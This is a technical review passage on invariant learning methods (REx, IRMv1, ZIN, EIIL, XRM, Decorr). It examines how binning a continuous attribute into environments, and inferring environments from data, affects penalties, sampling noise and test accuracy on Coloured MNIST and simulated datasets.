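The penalty also has to outweigh colour's lower average loss (0.15, against 0.25 for shape). With two bins, REx selects shape if the penalty's weight is more than 40 times that of the average loss. With 1,024 bins, the weight must be more than 82 times as large, and with 2,000 or more bins, no weight is large enough.

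Networks train on log loss, which changes the calculation. Suppose the colour classifier is 85% confident and the shape classifier 75%, matching their average accuracy. Colour's rare mistakes then produce such large losses that its losses are noisier than shape's, and its penalty is larger at every number of bins. But noise also gives shape a penalty, while a constant prediction of 50% has the same loss on every image and therefore no penalty. With two bins, the constant prediction beats shape only if the penalty weight exceeds about 29,000. With 1,024 bins, a weight of 28 is enough.

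The table compares fixed classifiers, and a trained network can do worse because it can also fit the noise. Lin and colleagues' networks performed close to chance at 1,024 bins, although the shape classifier still does better in the table at that number.

Finer bins add noise, so they help only while they also capture more of the drift. Each bin that Lin and colleagues add brings a new draw of colour's loss, but cutting a smooth drift more finely produces neighbouring bins with nearly the same loss. In the cyclical drift from the previous section, colour's agreement with the label moves between 70% and 90%, with a variance of 0.005 over a full cycle. Three equal bins capture 68% of that variance and 12 capture 98%. Going from 12 bins to 365 can add at most another 2%, while the noise grows thirtyfold.

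### Subtracting the noise

One repair is to estimate $s^2$ from the spread of losses inside each bin and subtract the expected noise from the penalty. In the 0–1 example, the corrected penalty has an expected value of 0.0025 for colour and 0 for shape, for any bin size of two or more images. The corrected penalty is still noisy, but averaging over many bins reduces the noise. With 25 images per bin, its standard deviation is about 0.0002 for either feature, so it almost always ranks them correctly. With two images per bin, it ranks them correctly about 96% of the time. For a choice between two fixed classifiers, subtraction therefore removes most of the problem that Proposition 1 describes.

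IRMv1 needs a similar correction because its penalty is a squared average, which noise inflates. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces an estimator that writes the penalty as a sum of separate terms, so standard finite-sample tools apply. It also shows that a penalty below $\varepsilon$ places a model within about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the ideal solution, so halving that bound requires a penalty four times smaller.

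Subtraction can't work with one image per bin, because a single loss has no spread to measure. Measuring spread would require pooling neighbouring images, which amounts to using wider bins.

The corrected penalty can be negative by chance, and training a network with millions of parameters can find settings where it is. A network that memorises its training set has almost no loss in any bin, so there is no difference between bins to penalise and no noise to subtract. Estimating the penalty on held-out images would help with both problems, but would leave fewer images for training.

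Subtraction also does not remove real differences in loss, which even an invariant feature can have. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) points out that an invariant predictor has different losses in two environments if the distribution of the invariant features shifts between them. Suppose shape is wrong for 10% of clean digits and 40% of smudged ones in every bin. The error rate is then 25% in a bin where half the digits are smudged and 17.5% in a bin where a quarter are. The variance between these two rates is 0.0014, more than half of colour's 0.0025, and a larger sample would not reduce it. The paper's alternative compares weighted losses and reduces to the V-REx penalty when the weights are equal.

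Nor can subtraction recover a drift that the cut points average out, as bins of a whole cycle do.

### A test that allows for noise

IRM's original constraint requires one classifier to be exactly optimal in every environment, so it doesn't allow for noise. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with three environments. Shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time in each, while colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and IRM finds the invariant predictor. The paper then changes shape's error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for colour, to imitate finite samples, and there may no longer be an exactly invariant predictor. An error of half a percentage point is typical of bins with about 7,500 images, so the constraint needs some tolerance even with large bins, and more with smaller ones.

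A statistical test sets this tolerance by working out how large a difference noise alone would produce. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, do this for data in time order when nobody knows where the environments begin and end. They assume that the outcome is a linear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, with the same coefficients and noise level throughout. To test a candidate set of causes, they:

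1. regress the outcome on the candidates using all the data, and rescale the residuals (the errors of the fit) so that the unknown noise level drops out;
2. place a grid of possible change points along the sequence, and compare the regression coefficients and residual variances between the resulting blocks;
3. repeat these calculations many times on simulated noise;
4. reject the set if the observed difference is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

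With enough simulations, the test wrongly rejects an invariant set at the chosen rate for any grid. Finer blocks also add noise to the simulations, which raises the threshold. A bad grid reduces the test's power to detect real changes. If the test misses them, invariant causal prediction accepts more sets and so identifies fewer causes.

Fitting a model within each block can reveal a change that a pooled fit hides. In one example, an outcome rises with a predictor for the first 100 observations and falls with it for the next 100. The pooled regression has a slope near zero, and a plot of its residuals against time shows nothing unusual. Separate regressions on the two halves have slopes of +1 and −1.

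For their test to have power, Pfister and colleagues require even the smallest block to keep growing with the sample. They suggest using on the order of $\log n$ grid points. The test can then detect changes that shrink as the sample grows, provided they shrink more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. For 50,000 observations, $\log n$ is about 11. This is only a guide, because the theory doesn't specify the constant, but it is far below the 2,000 bins at which REx's penalties reversed.

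More blocks can still help. The test combines the differences between pairs of blocks into one statistic, either their sum or their maximum. In one simulation with 200 observations, the true changes came after observations 15 and 30, giving environments of 15, 15 and 170 observations. With cuts only at those two points, the summed statistic identified one of the true causes in about 20% of runs. Splitting the largest environment into smaller blocks raised that rate significantly, even though nothing changes within it.

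Cutting the large environment into three raises power because it triples the number of terms that compare that environment with the first one. The three blocks are still large enough for fairly precise estimates, so an informative comparison gets more weight in the sum. With too many cuts, each block becomes so noisy that power falls below what it was before any cuts.

A maximum shouldn't gain in this way because it depends only on the single largest difference. Splitting a uniform environment doesn't create a larger true difference, but it gives noise more chances to produce a large one. Pfister and colleagues offer this as intuition and report the splitting experiment only for the sum. In their other simulations, the maximum did slightly worse than the sum when the smallest blocks had too few observations, possibly because the noisiest comparisons dominate the maximum.

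The same kind of split can weaken the V-REx penalty, which is based on the variance of the loss across environments. Suppose colour predicts the wrong label 20% of the time in an environment with a tenth of the data, and 10% of the time in another with the rest. With one bin per environment, the error rate of a classifier that uses only colour has a variance of 0.0025 across bins. Cutting the large environment into nine bins, each the size of the small one, lowers the variance to 0.0009 because nine of the ten bins now have the same true error rate. Each of those nine bins also has fewer samples, so its estimated error rate is noisier.

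### Thin bins in the tail

The calculations for Coloured MNIST assumed that each bin holds the same number of examples. Equal-width bins hold very different numbers when the attribute is skewed, as income is.

If an attribute of 50,000 images follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, cutting it at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 puts about 31,600 images in the lowest of the ten bins and about 29, 11 and 6 in the top three. A classifier that uses shape and has a true error rate of 25% in every bin would then have an expected REx penalty of about 0.005 from sampling noise alone, twice the true variance of colour's error rate in Coloured MNIST. The two smallest bins, with 17 images between them, contribute over 80% of this penalty. With ten equal-count bins, the penalty would be 0.00003.

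Group DRO has a similar problem because it optimizes for the bin with the highest loss. A classifier with a true error rate of 25% misclassifies at least three of six images about 17% of the time, so a bin with few images can easily look like the worst one by chance.

Equal-count bins reduce noise by merging values that may have little in common. In this example, the lowest of ten equal-count bins runs from 0 to 0.1, and the highest from 2.3 to about 11. The attribute varies as much inside the top bin as it does in the whole dataset. Suppose colour agrees with the label 85% of the time when the attribute is below 7 and 15% of the time when it is above 7. The 46 or so images above 7 make up less than 1% of the top bin and lower its agreement rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Sampling error in that bin is about 0.5 points, so the reversal would be hard to notice there, though it would be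 clear if those images had their own bin.

One compromise is to start with equal-width bins and merge neighbours until each has a minimum number of images. Putting everything above 7 into one bin lowers the penalty on shape from 0.005 to 0.0009 and keeps the unusual images together. Another is to weight each bin by its share of the data, as FairGroups does when it chooses cut points. Weighting lowers the penalty to 0.00003 without merging, but the images above 7 then carry less than a thousandth of the total weight. The better choice depends on whether the learner must work well for rare values or only on average.

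### Binning the features instead

An invariance test can also bin the features. The test has to compare labels between environments at the same feature values, and hardly any two examples match exactly when the features are continuous. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, studies tests that group similar feature values into strata. The study's five environments are given, so they don't need to be cut from a continuous attribute. Patel uses k-means to cluster examples with similar features, then compares environments within each cluster. The test shuffles the environment labels inside the clusters to find out how large a difference chance would produce.

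Patel ran several designs on simulated data with 2,000 examples and ten features, and tested the set of true causes of the outcome. The simulation makes this set invariant, so every rejection is a false positive, and a well-calibrated test should reject 5% of the time. The three false-positive columns are for a linear relationship between causes and outcome, a non-linear one that keeps rising, and one that levels off. Power is how often the test rejects a set that contains the causes and one effect of the outcome.

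| Test design | Linear | Rising | Levelling off | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata by the model's prediction, simpler model | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Flexible model, no strata | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Flexible model, strata by features | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.280 |

Grouping examples by their predicted outcome fails because very different feature values can lead to the same prediction. The features therefore still differ between environments within each group, and the test wrongly registers this as a change in how the outcome depends on them.

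Grouping by the features themselves gives false-positive rates of 0.060 to 0.087. Each rate comes from 150 runs, so its standard error is about 0.018 if the true rate is 0.05. Only 0.087 is more than two standard errors above 0.05. Patel calls the test approximately calibrated. The test rejects too often in the levelling-off case, but much less often than the same model without strata.

Stratifying reduced power from 0.860 to 0.280. Each stratum has fewer comparable examples from each environment, and once the test accounts for the true causes, an effect of the outcome can explain little more. Adjusting for the remaining variation within each stratum brought the false-positive rates to between 0.040 and 0.080, but reduced power further to 0.160.

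Patel's rates show how well a test performs with five known environments, so they don't indicate how finely to cut time or colour. Binning an index variable and also stratifying on the features divides the sample twice. With 2,000 examples, five time bins and ten feature strata leave an average of 40 examples in each combination. With twenty time bins, the average falls to 10.

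## Groupings learned from the data: proofs and tests

Binning an attribute requires knowing which attribute matters and where to cut it. Several methods instead learn the groups from the training data. Some need only inputs and labels, while others also use a recorded variable such as time.

### Splitting by a reference model's mistakes

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) is the soft-grouping method of Creager and colleagues mentioned earlier. It freezes a reference model, usually trained by ERM, and searches for the two environments that maximise that model's IRMv1 penalty. The search starts from a random probability that each example belongs to the first environment and adjusts these probabilities to increase the penalty. EIIL then randomly assigns each example to one of the two environments according to its final probability. Finally, it trains a new model from scratch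 on these environments, using IRM, Group DRO or another invariance method.

When the reference model outputs a single score, the best split is easy to work out. Let $s_i$ be the log-odds that the model gives to label 1 for example $i$, and $\hat y_i$ the corresponding probability. Under log loss, the example adds

$$(\hat y_i - y_i)\, s_i$$

to the gradient inside the penalty. This term is negative if the model classifies the example correctly and positive if it doesn't. Terms of opposite sign cancel when they share an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment holds the model's correct answers and the other holds its mistakes.

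On Coloured MNIST, ERM relies on colour, so colour predicts the label correctly for every image in one inferred environment and for none in the other. Creager and colleagues measure the contrast between environments as the difference in the probability of label 1 at a given colour. It is 0.1 for the original environments and 1, the maximum, for the inferred ones. IRM reached 68.4% test accuracy with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones. The 2.9-point gap is only slightly larger than the spread between runs, which was 2.7 points for the inferred environments and 2.3 for the original ones.

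These groups depend on the label, which would normally disqualify them for an invariance test. Shape still passes because the dataset was made by choosing at random, independently of label and shape, whether each image's colour agrees with its label. Shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each environment.

A faster version uses bins. It sorts examples into strata $b$ by the reference model's output and scores a split by

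$$\sum_b \Big( \sum_{i \in b} y_i q_i - \sum_{i \in b} y_i (1 - q_i) \Big)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to the first environment and the labels are −1 and +1. The reference model treats all examples in a stratum alike, so the environments differ most when one takes all the positive examples and the other all the negative ones.

The score doesn't depend on which environment gets the positive examples in each stratum, but the result does. In the earlier example of tinted digits, the probability of label 1 equals the colour intensity. Suppose a colour-only reference model sorts these images into ten equal strata. If the first environment gets the positive examples in all ten, environment and label are identical, and shape fails the invariance condition. If it gets them only in the five bright strata, the split again separates the reference model's correct answers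 from its mistakes, and shape passes. All 1,024 possible assignments have the maximum score, but shape passes only in the 252 that give the first environment the positive examples in exactly five strata.

Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the score has several optima. When they used the binned version on 269,038 comments labelled for toxicity, the environments matched the split between the reference model's correct and incorrect answers.

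### What the reference model must have learned

EIIL works when the reference model's mistakes come from the spurious feature. In the tinted-digit example, ERM doesn't produce such a model, because it does best by using shape and colour together. The table gives the accuracy of each single-feature classifier in the two environments that EIIL would form from the ERM model.

| Reference model | Environment | Share of images | Colour only | Shape only |
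|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Correct answers | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Colour only | Mistakes | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Shape and colour (ERM) | Correct answers | 81% | 83% | 87% |
| Shape and colour (ERM) | Mistakes | 19% | 42% | 25% |

With the ERM reference, shape looks less stable than colour because its accuracy differs by 62 percentage points between the environments, compared with 41 for colour. REx would therefore penalise shape, the feature it should keep.

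Creager and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL performed between ERM and IRM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. A hand-coded colour classifier worked as the reference model at every noise level.

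On Waterbirds, partly trained reference models worked better than fully trained ones, perhaps because networks learn background colour early. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO reached 84.6% using the true groups. However, EIIL still needed group labels for the validation data on which its settings were chosen.

### One distribution with two invariant features

A better reference model can't solve the problem in general, because inputs and labels alone do not determine which features are invariant. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this, and its example describes a pooled training set by how often shape and colour agree with the label.

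| | Shape agrees | Shape disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees | 63.75% | 21.25% |
| Colour disagrees | 11.25% | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these numbers. The first generates the label from shape, with 75% agreement, and then colour from the label, with 80% agreement in one environment and 90% in the other. This is Coloured MNIST, where shape is the invariant feature. The second generates the label from colour, with 85% agreement, and then shape from the label, with 80% agreement in one environment and 70% in the other, so colour is the invariant feature.

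The general proof reverses the order of generation. The reversed process draws the spurious feature first, then the label given that feature, and then the original invariant feature given both. The joint distribution is unchanged, but the spurious feature is now the cause. Identifying the real process therefore requires an assumption or further information. Neither more images nor any binning of the pooled inputs and labels would be enough.

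Environment labels provide such information because they show whether colour's or shape's agreement with the class label changes. To test this, Lin, Tan and colleagues used the second process to build MCOLOR, a dataset in which shape agrees with the class label only 10% of the time at test. The table gives test accuracy. Learning from Failure (LfF), another method without environment labels, gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong.

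| Method | Environments given? | Coloured MNIST (shape invariant) | MCOLOR (colour invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Colour is the more accurate feature in both training sets, so each time EIIL's reference model learns colour and the final model avoids it. EIIL's 67.2% on Coloured MNIST therefore shows that its assumption suits that dataset, not that EIIL can discover which feature is invariant.

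### Groups computed from time or location

ZIN, the method proposed alongside the theorem, gets its further information from an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as a timestamp or a map position. A small network $\rho$ reads $Z$ and divides each example among $K$ groups, with shares $\rho^{(1)}(Z), \dots, \rho^{(K)}(Z)$ that add up to 1. The full objective is

$$\min_{\omega, \Phi} \; \max_{\rho, \{\omega_k\}} \; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega, \Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k, \Phi) \Big].$$

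Here $R$ is the average loss, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the same loss weighted by each example's share in group $k$. All groups share the classifier $\omega$, while $\omega_k$ is the best classifier for group $k$ alone. Each bracket measures how much the loss on group $k$ would fall if the group had its own classifier. The grouping network is trained to find groups that make these reductions as large as possible, while the feature extractor $\Phi$ is trained to find features that bring them to zero.

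Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that the objective selects exactly the invariant features under two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no grouping computed from $Z$ says anything more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping computed from $Z$ changes its relation to the label.

The objective discards an invariant feature if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The proofs also assume a sufficiently flexible model, a suitable penalty weight and features that each add information of their own. They cover selection among observed features and linear mixtures of features, but not the features that a deep network learns from pixels.

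The first condition restricts the choice of $Z$ much as the non-descendant rule does, and it also excludes direct causes of the label. If a disease is more common in winter for reasons that the scans don't show, the date adds information about the diagnosis and violates the condition.

Groups computed from the label, or from inputs and label together, also break it, as does giving every example its own free weight. Lin, Tan and colleagues list EIIL as a case of free weighting, but their proof applies to groupings that can change in response to the features the model is currently using. EIIL fixes its groups in advance using the reference model, which is why it can succeed on Coloured MNIST without a guarantee.

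When $Z$ is continuous, as with timestamps, hardly any two training examples share a value. With finite data, a flexible enough grouping network could therefore also give each example its own weight and fit the noise in the labels. The network in ZIN has two layers and 32 hidden units, which limits this, but the theory doesn't establish how small it should be.

A learned group can, however, combine several separate intervals. If colour's agreement with the label follows a daily cycle, a network could put the half of each day with higher agreement in one group and the half with lower agreement in the other. Bins of whole days would average out this cycle.

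The experiments use a simplified procedure that trains an ERM model while fitting $\rho$ to maximise a gradient penalty like IRMv1's, then freezes the groups and trains the final model. This resembles EIIL, except that the groups can depend only on $Z$. The restriction reduces the harm from a reference model that uses shape as well as colour, because shape's relation to the label doesn't change with time.

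### How ZIN performed with continuous variables

The first simulation has one invariant feature, one spurious feature and a time index from 0 to 1. The spurious feature agrees with the label at one rate in the first half of the time range and at another in the second. ZIN receives each example's time but not the point where the rate changes, whereas IRM receives the true split into halves. The table gives the lowest accuracy over four test sets in which the spurious feature's agreement with the label ranges from 99.9% to 10%.

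| Spurious agreement in the two halves | Invariant agreement | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, 70% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 99.9%, 90% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN comes within a point of IRM in both cases. The index is continuous, but the change is a single jump. The result therefore shows that ZIN can find one unknown cut point, but not how well it handles gradual drift.

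A second simulation divided a square map into quarters. In one setting, the spurious feature's agreement was 99.9% in two quarters and 80% in the other two, so the agreement changed along only one of the two coordinates. Lin, Tan and colleagues varied which inputs the grouping network received.

| Input to the grouping network | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3% |
| The coordinate along which the link changes | 77.2% |
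| The coordinate along which it doesn't change | 16.8% |
| The features | 26.0% |
| The features and the label | 58.9% |

When given an uninformative coordinate, ZIN did no better than ERM, which scored 16.6%. Grouping by the features also failed, because one feature is an effect of the label.

The number of groups $K$ had little effect, especially from four upwards, both in this simulation and on the CelebA face images. Hand-made bins tend to be more sensitive to their number, since every extra cut point divides the data further, whereas ZIN can give two groups nearly the same make-up. When two quarters had 99.9% agreement and two had 70%, ZIN merged the matching quarters and reached 87.2% in the worst case, against 82.2% for IRM with all four true quarters. None of the experiments used hundreds of groups, where sampling noise overwhelms a penalty.

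One experiment compares ZIN with hand-made bins. The models predict house prices from 17 variables, training on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and testing on houses built from 1950 to 2000. Lin, Tan and colleagues gave IRM and Group DRO five ten-year bins, and gave ZIN the exact building year. They also normalised prices within each year, which removes the year's effect on the average price and helps meet ZIN's first condition.

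| Method | Groups | Mean test error | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM | Five ten-year bins | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| Group DRO | Five ten-year bins | 0.689 | 1.005 |
| ZIN | Learned from building year | 0.334 | 0.482 |

ZIN's mean squared error is about 25% lower than that of IRM with ten-year bins, which barely improved on ERM. ZIN uses two groups by default, so the two methods differ in the number of groups as well as their boundaries. Testing IRM with two hand-made bins would have helped to separate these effects. The comparison also has no error bars and uses only one set of bins.

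In a land-cover task, models trained on satellite data from outside Africa classified data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% when it grouped by latitude and longitude and 62.5% when it grouped by climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. Climate partly determines what grows in a place, so it probably violates the first condition. Grouping by climate still beat ERM, which suggests that ZIN can improve on ERM even when the condition is mildly violated.

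### Grouping by correlated inputs

Decorr, from Liao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Decorr*, ignores the label when it forms groups. In noisy data, two people with identical inputs can have different outcomes by chance, and a method that groups by outcome may put them in different environments for that reason alone. Decorr instead looks for a subset of examples whose features are nearly uncorrelated. It gives each example a weight and minimises

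$$\sum_{i \neq j} r_{ij}^2,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the weighted correlation between features $i$ and $j$. A penalty keeps the subset near its intended size. The weights then serve as probabilities for drawing the first environment, and the procedure repeats on the remaining examples.

Liao and colleagues tested this by pooling simulated data from two or three environments and measuring each method's error in estimating the known coefficients. With two environments and 20 dimensions, the error was 0.02 for IRM with the true environments, 0.09 for Decorr with IRM, 0.28 for both ERM and k-means clustering with IRM, and 0.38 for EIIL. With three environments and two dimensions, EIIL did better than Decorr, with an error of 0.17 against 0.25.

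Groups formed without the label can still depend on its effects, because the inputs may include some of them. In the tinted-digit example, with colour simplified to bright or dark, Decorr would split the data into one half where shape and colour are uncorrelated and another where they are strongly correlated. Shape and colour would each predict the label correctly 70% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second, so an invariance method would have no basis for preferring either. Liao and colleagues justify Decorr by assuming that the label's distribution given all the inputs is the same in training and at test. That assumption fails in Coloured MNIST when the colours reverse.

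Decorr is also slightly sensitive to the number of groups. In an image-classification comparison in *Coping with Change* (2023), its accuracy fell steadily from 90.84% with two groups to 90.20% with six, possibly because the groups were smaller.

### Assuming that the spurious feature is easy to learn

*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) makes EIIL's reliance on mistakes more systematic. XRM trains two networks on random halves of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM may change that example's training label to match the mistake. This pushes both networks towards whatever is easiest to learn. The examples that either network gets wrong then form one environment, and the rest form the other.

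Group DRO had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.1% over seven datasets with XRM's groups, compared with 70.1% with groups defined by people. The whole advantage comes from Coloured MNIST, without which the averages are 79.5% for XRM and 80.1% for the human groups. Matching human annotation is still a strong result, particularly because XRM needs no group labels for tuning. Without those labels, EIIL had a worst-group accuracy of 64.5% on Waterbirds in the same comparison, against 88.1% for XRM.

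The impossibility theorem also applies to XRM. The paper tests XRM on four versions of Coloured MNIST. The first and second rows below have identical pooled training data, as do the third and fourth.

| Invariant feature | More accurate feature in training | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Invariant feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
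| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | Shape | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM wins whenever shape is invariant and loses whenever colour is, regardless of which is more accurate in training. Colour is easier for a network to learn, so XRM treats it as spurious. This is often reasonable for skin tone or brightness in photographs, but it would be a mistake in a task where colour is the real signal, such as judging whether fruit is ripe.

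### Trees fitted to each variable

Guerrero Santillan (2023), in *A Step Towards the Applicability of Algorithms Based on Invariant Causal Learning*, creates environments for invariant causal prediction by fitting a separate decision tree to each input variable. Each tree predicts the label from its variable alone, and its leaves, which are intervals of that variable, become the environments. The procedure accepts a variable as a cause only if it passes the invariance test on the environments from its own tree.

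The main problem is cutting a variable that the label influences, rather than using the label to place the cut points. Any cut points are legitimate on a variable that the label doesn't influence. For the tinted digits, a tree with two leaves would cut colour intensity at 0.5, which gives the same bins that earlier led invariant causal prediction to identify colour as the cause of the label.

Testing each variable on its own bins makes the error hard to detect. Once the exact value of a variable is known, its bin can't add information, so causes and effects both pass. The test compares the errors of a linear regression across the bins, so it can detect only a poor fit, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. A true cause may therefore fail if its relationship is curved, while an effect passes if its relationship is linear.

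Guerrero Santillan reports that the method found every causal link in three simulated datasets, with false discovery rates of 0% to 4%, but says it cannot determine the direction of a link. The scores therefore support using it to find which variables are connected. They don't show that its bins separate causes from effects, which an invariance method needs.

### Adding constraints, and work since 2025

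Another approach keeps the label in the grouping step but penalises statistical dependence between group and label. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2022) trains a network with one output head per environment and assigns each example to the head that predicts it best. It also penalises groups in which the current invariant model has unequal losses.

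They tested the method on census data resampled so that race and sex predict income in training but are misleading at test. Worst-case accuracy was 77.5% with both penalties. Without the penalty on label dependence, it was 41.3%, about the same as ERM's 40.7%. In the ten-strata example above, requiring group and label to be independent would leave exactly the 252 assignments in which shape passes. But the penalty can't distinguish Coloured MNIST from MCOLOR, because in both, splitting the data by whether colour predicts the label correctly gives groups that are independent of the label.

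*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (2023) proves that a partition learned from attributes independent of the label can work without an auxiliary variable. The proof requires conditions on the data that supply the information missing from the pooled distribution.

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) extends environment inference to trajectories, assigning each whole trajectory to an environment even when the number of environments is unknown. It chooses the assignment that minimises prediction loss, whereas EIIL and ZIN maximise a penalty. A trajectory contains many measurements, so it gives more evidence about its environment than one labelled image does.

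For graphs such as molecules, *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) first separates "stable" from "environmental" features, then forms environments by k-means clustering on the environmental ones. If the first step misclassifies a feature, the error carries over to the clusters. The guarantees in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* don't assume that an invariant representation exists, so they can't be used to show that a learned feature is invariant.

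*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) adds two checks on the groups before training. The first requires at least one input feature to share at least 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits) of information with the environment. All of the paper's constructed environments exceeded this threshold by a factor of at least seven. The second checks that the inputs account for the association between the environment and the label.

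The check can catch groups that are close to random, which would make the penalty ineffective, but not groups based on an effect of the label. For example, cutting the tinted digits into equal bright and dark halves gives 0.69 nats, well above the threshold, and the bins add no information to the inputs because they are computed from one of them. The bins therefore pass the check, even though colour meets the invariance condition on them and shape does not.

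## Simulations in which the right answer is known

In a simulation, the experimenter decides which feature is invariant, how the spurious one drifts and how many examples there are. If changing only the number of bins changes accuracy, the bins are the cause. That conclusion is rarely possible with real data, but a simulation can't show how common its conditions are in practice. Lin and colleagues ran three simulations of this kind, each with a fixed sample size and bins of equal width.

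### Two environments split into 1,024

The first simulation uses ordinary Coloured MNIST, with 50,000 training images in two environments where colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues gave each image in the first environment a random time index from 1 to 512, and each image in the second an index from 513 to 1,024. They then split the index into 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 1,024 bins. Test accuracy for IRMv1 and REx fell as the number of bins rose, reaching 50.4% and 51.7% respectively with 1,024 bins of about 50 images each. Seven other invariance methods scored between 47.2% and 58.3% with 1,024 bins.

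Colour's agreement with the label changes only at index 513, and every split has a cut there. Within each half, bins differ only by chance, so the extra cuts add noise but no information. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of over-splitting but does not test badly placed cuts. With three equal bins, for example, the middle bin would mix the two environments. The agreement rates would be 90%, 85% and 80%, and the variance of colour's error rate would fall from 0.0025 to 0.0017. A single cut a quarter of the way along would lower it to 0.0011.

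The result also differs from the failure in Proposition 1, where noise leads REx to select the spurious feature. A model that used only colour would score 10% at test. A score near 50% suggests that the model has either learned nothing or mixed shape and colour. The earlier calculation for log loss makes the first explanation plausible, because at 1,024 bins a constant prediction beats shape once the penalty weight reaches 28. Training accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, but Lin and colleagues report only test accuracy for this experiment.

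### Reading scores around 50%

The two labels are about equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Shape predicts the correct label 75% of the time at test, so relying on it raises accuracy. To score clearly below 50%, a model has to rely on a feature that usually predicts the wrong label at test, and colour is the only one that does.

Suppose that when shape and colour suggest different labels, a model follows colour a fraction $q$ of the time. If colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% at test, then

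$$\text{training accuracy} = 0.75 + 0.10\,q, \qquad \text{test accuracy} = 0.75 - 0.65\,q.$$

Test accuracy is 50% when $q$ is about 0.38, so a model can score the same as random guessing while following colour in more than a third of the conflicts. Its training accuracy would be about 79%, whereas a model that had learned nothing would score 50% in training too.

### Gradual drift in synthetic features

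The second simulation, which Lin and colleagues call the logit data, has 2,000 training examples spread along an index from 0 to 100. Each example has two invariant features, which agree with the label 90% of the time, and 20 spurious ones. The spurious features' agreement with the label varies along the index, either linearly or as a sine wave. The table gives mean test accuracy and standard deviation over three runs.

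| Bins | Examples per bin | IRMv1, linear | IRMv1, sine | REx, linear | REx, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 66.2 ± 4.3 | 39.7 ± 4.6 | 59.8 ± 1.2 |
| 4 | 500 | 55.4 ± 6.9 | 69.9 ± 2.4 | 55.8 ± 12.5 | 64.1 ± 11.3 |
| 5 | 400 | 39.4 ± 11.7 | 56.0 ± 3.9 | 50.8 ± 11.7 | 65.2 ± 5.8 |
| 8 | 250 | 47.9 ± 2.4 | 59.0 ± 5.3 | 46.5 ± 7.5 | 68.2 ± 5.5 |
| 16 | 125 | 30.7 ± 4.5 | 56.9 ± 5.0 | 44.1 ± 9.5 | 67.8 ± 6.6 |
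| 50 | 40 | 27.3 ± 1.0 | 42.7 ± 11.5 | 42.7 ± 11.5 | 61.2 ± 2.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 25.9 ± 2.9 | 41.3 ± 13.7 | 41.9 ± 0.5 | 63.3 ± 5.1 |

ERM scored 25.3% under linear drift and 36.2% under sine drift. A model using only the invariant features could reach at most 90%, so even the best binned results are far below that limit.

The clearest pattern is IRMv1's decline under linear drift, from 53% with two bins to 26% with 100, which is no better than ERM. This drop is far larger than the variation between runs. Here the model does end up relying on the spurious features, as Proposition 1 would suggest, although the proposition concerns REx.

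REx itself loses less accuracy when bins are small. Under sine drift it scored 63% with only 20 examples per bin, and the gap to its peak of 68% is about the size of the sampling error. The number of bins a sample can support therefore seems to depend on the objective and the shape of the drift as well as the sample size.

IRMv1's drop from 55.4% with four bins to 39.4% with five is odd. Four equal bins capture 94% of the variance of a linear drift and five capture 96%, so adding the fifth bin loses no signal. The number of examples per bin falls only from 500 to 400, too small a change to explain a 16-point drop.

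Chance might explain the gap, which is about two standard errors. With three runs at each setting, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. But IRMv1 also drops by 14 points between four and five bins under sine drift, where the runs vary less and the gap is more than five standard errors. If the sine wave completes one cycle, five bins again capture more of its variance than four (88% against 81%). The rows may instead come from separate batches of runs with different settings, since the paper's summary of best results considers only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bins. Whatever the reason, these results are not good evidence for preferring four bins to five. The decline from a few bins to 50 or 100 is more reliable.

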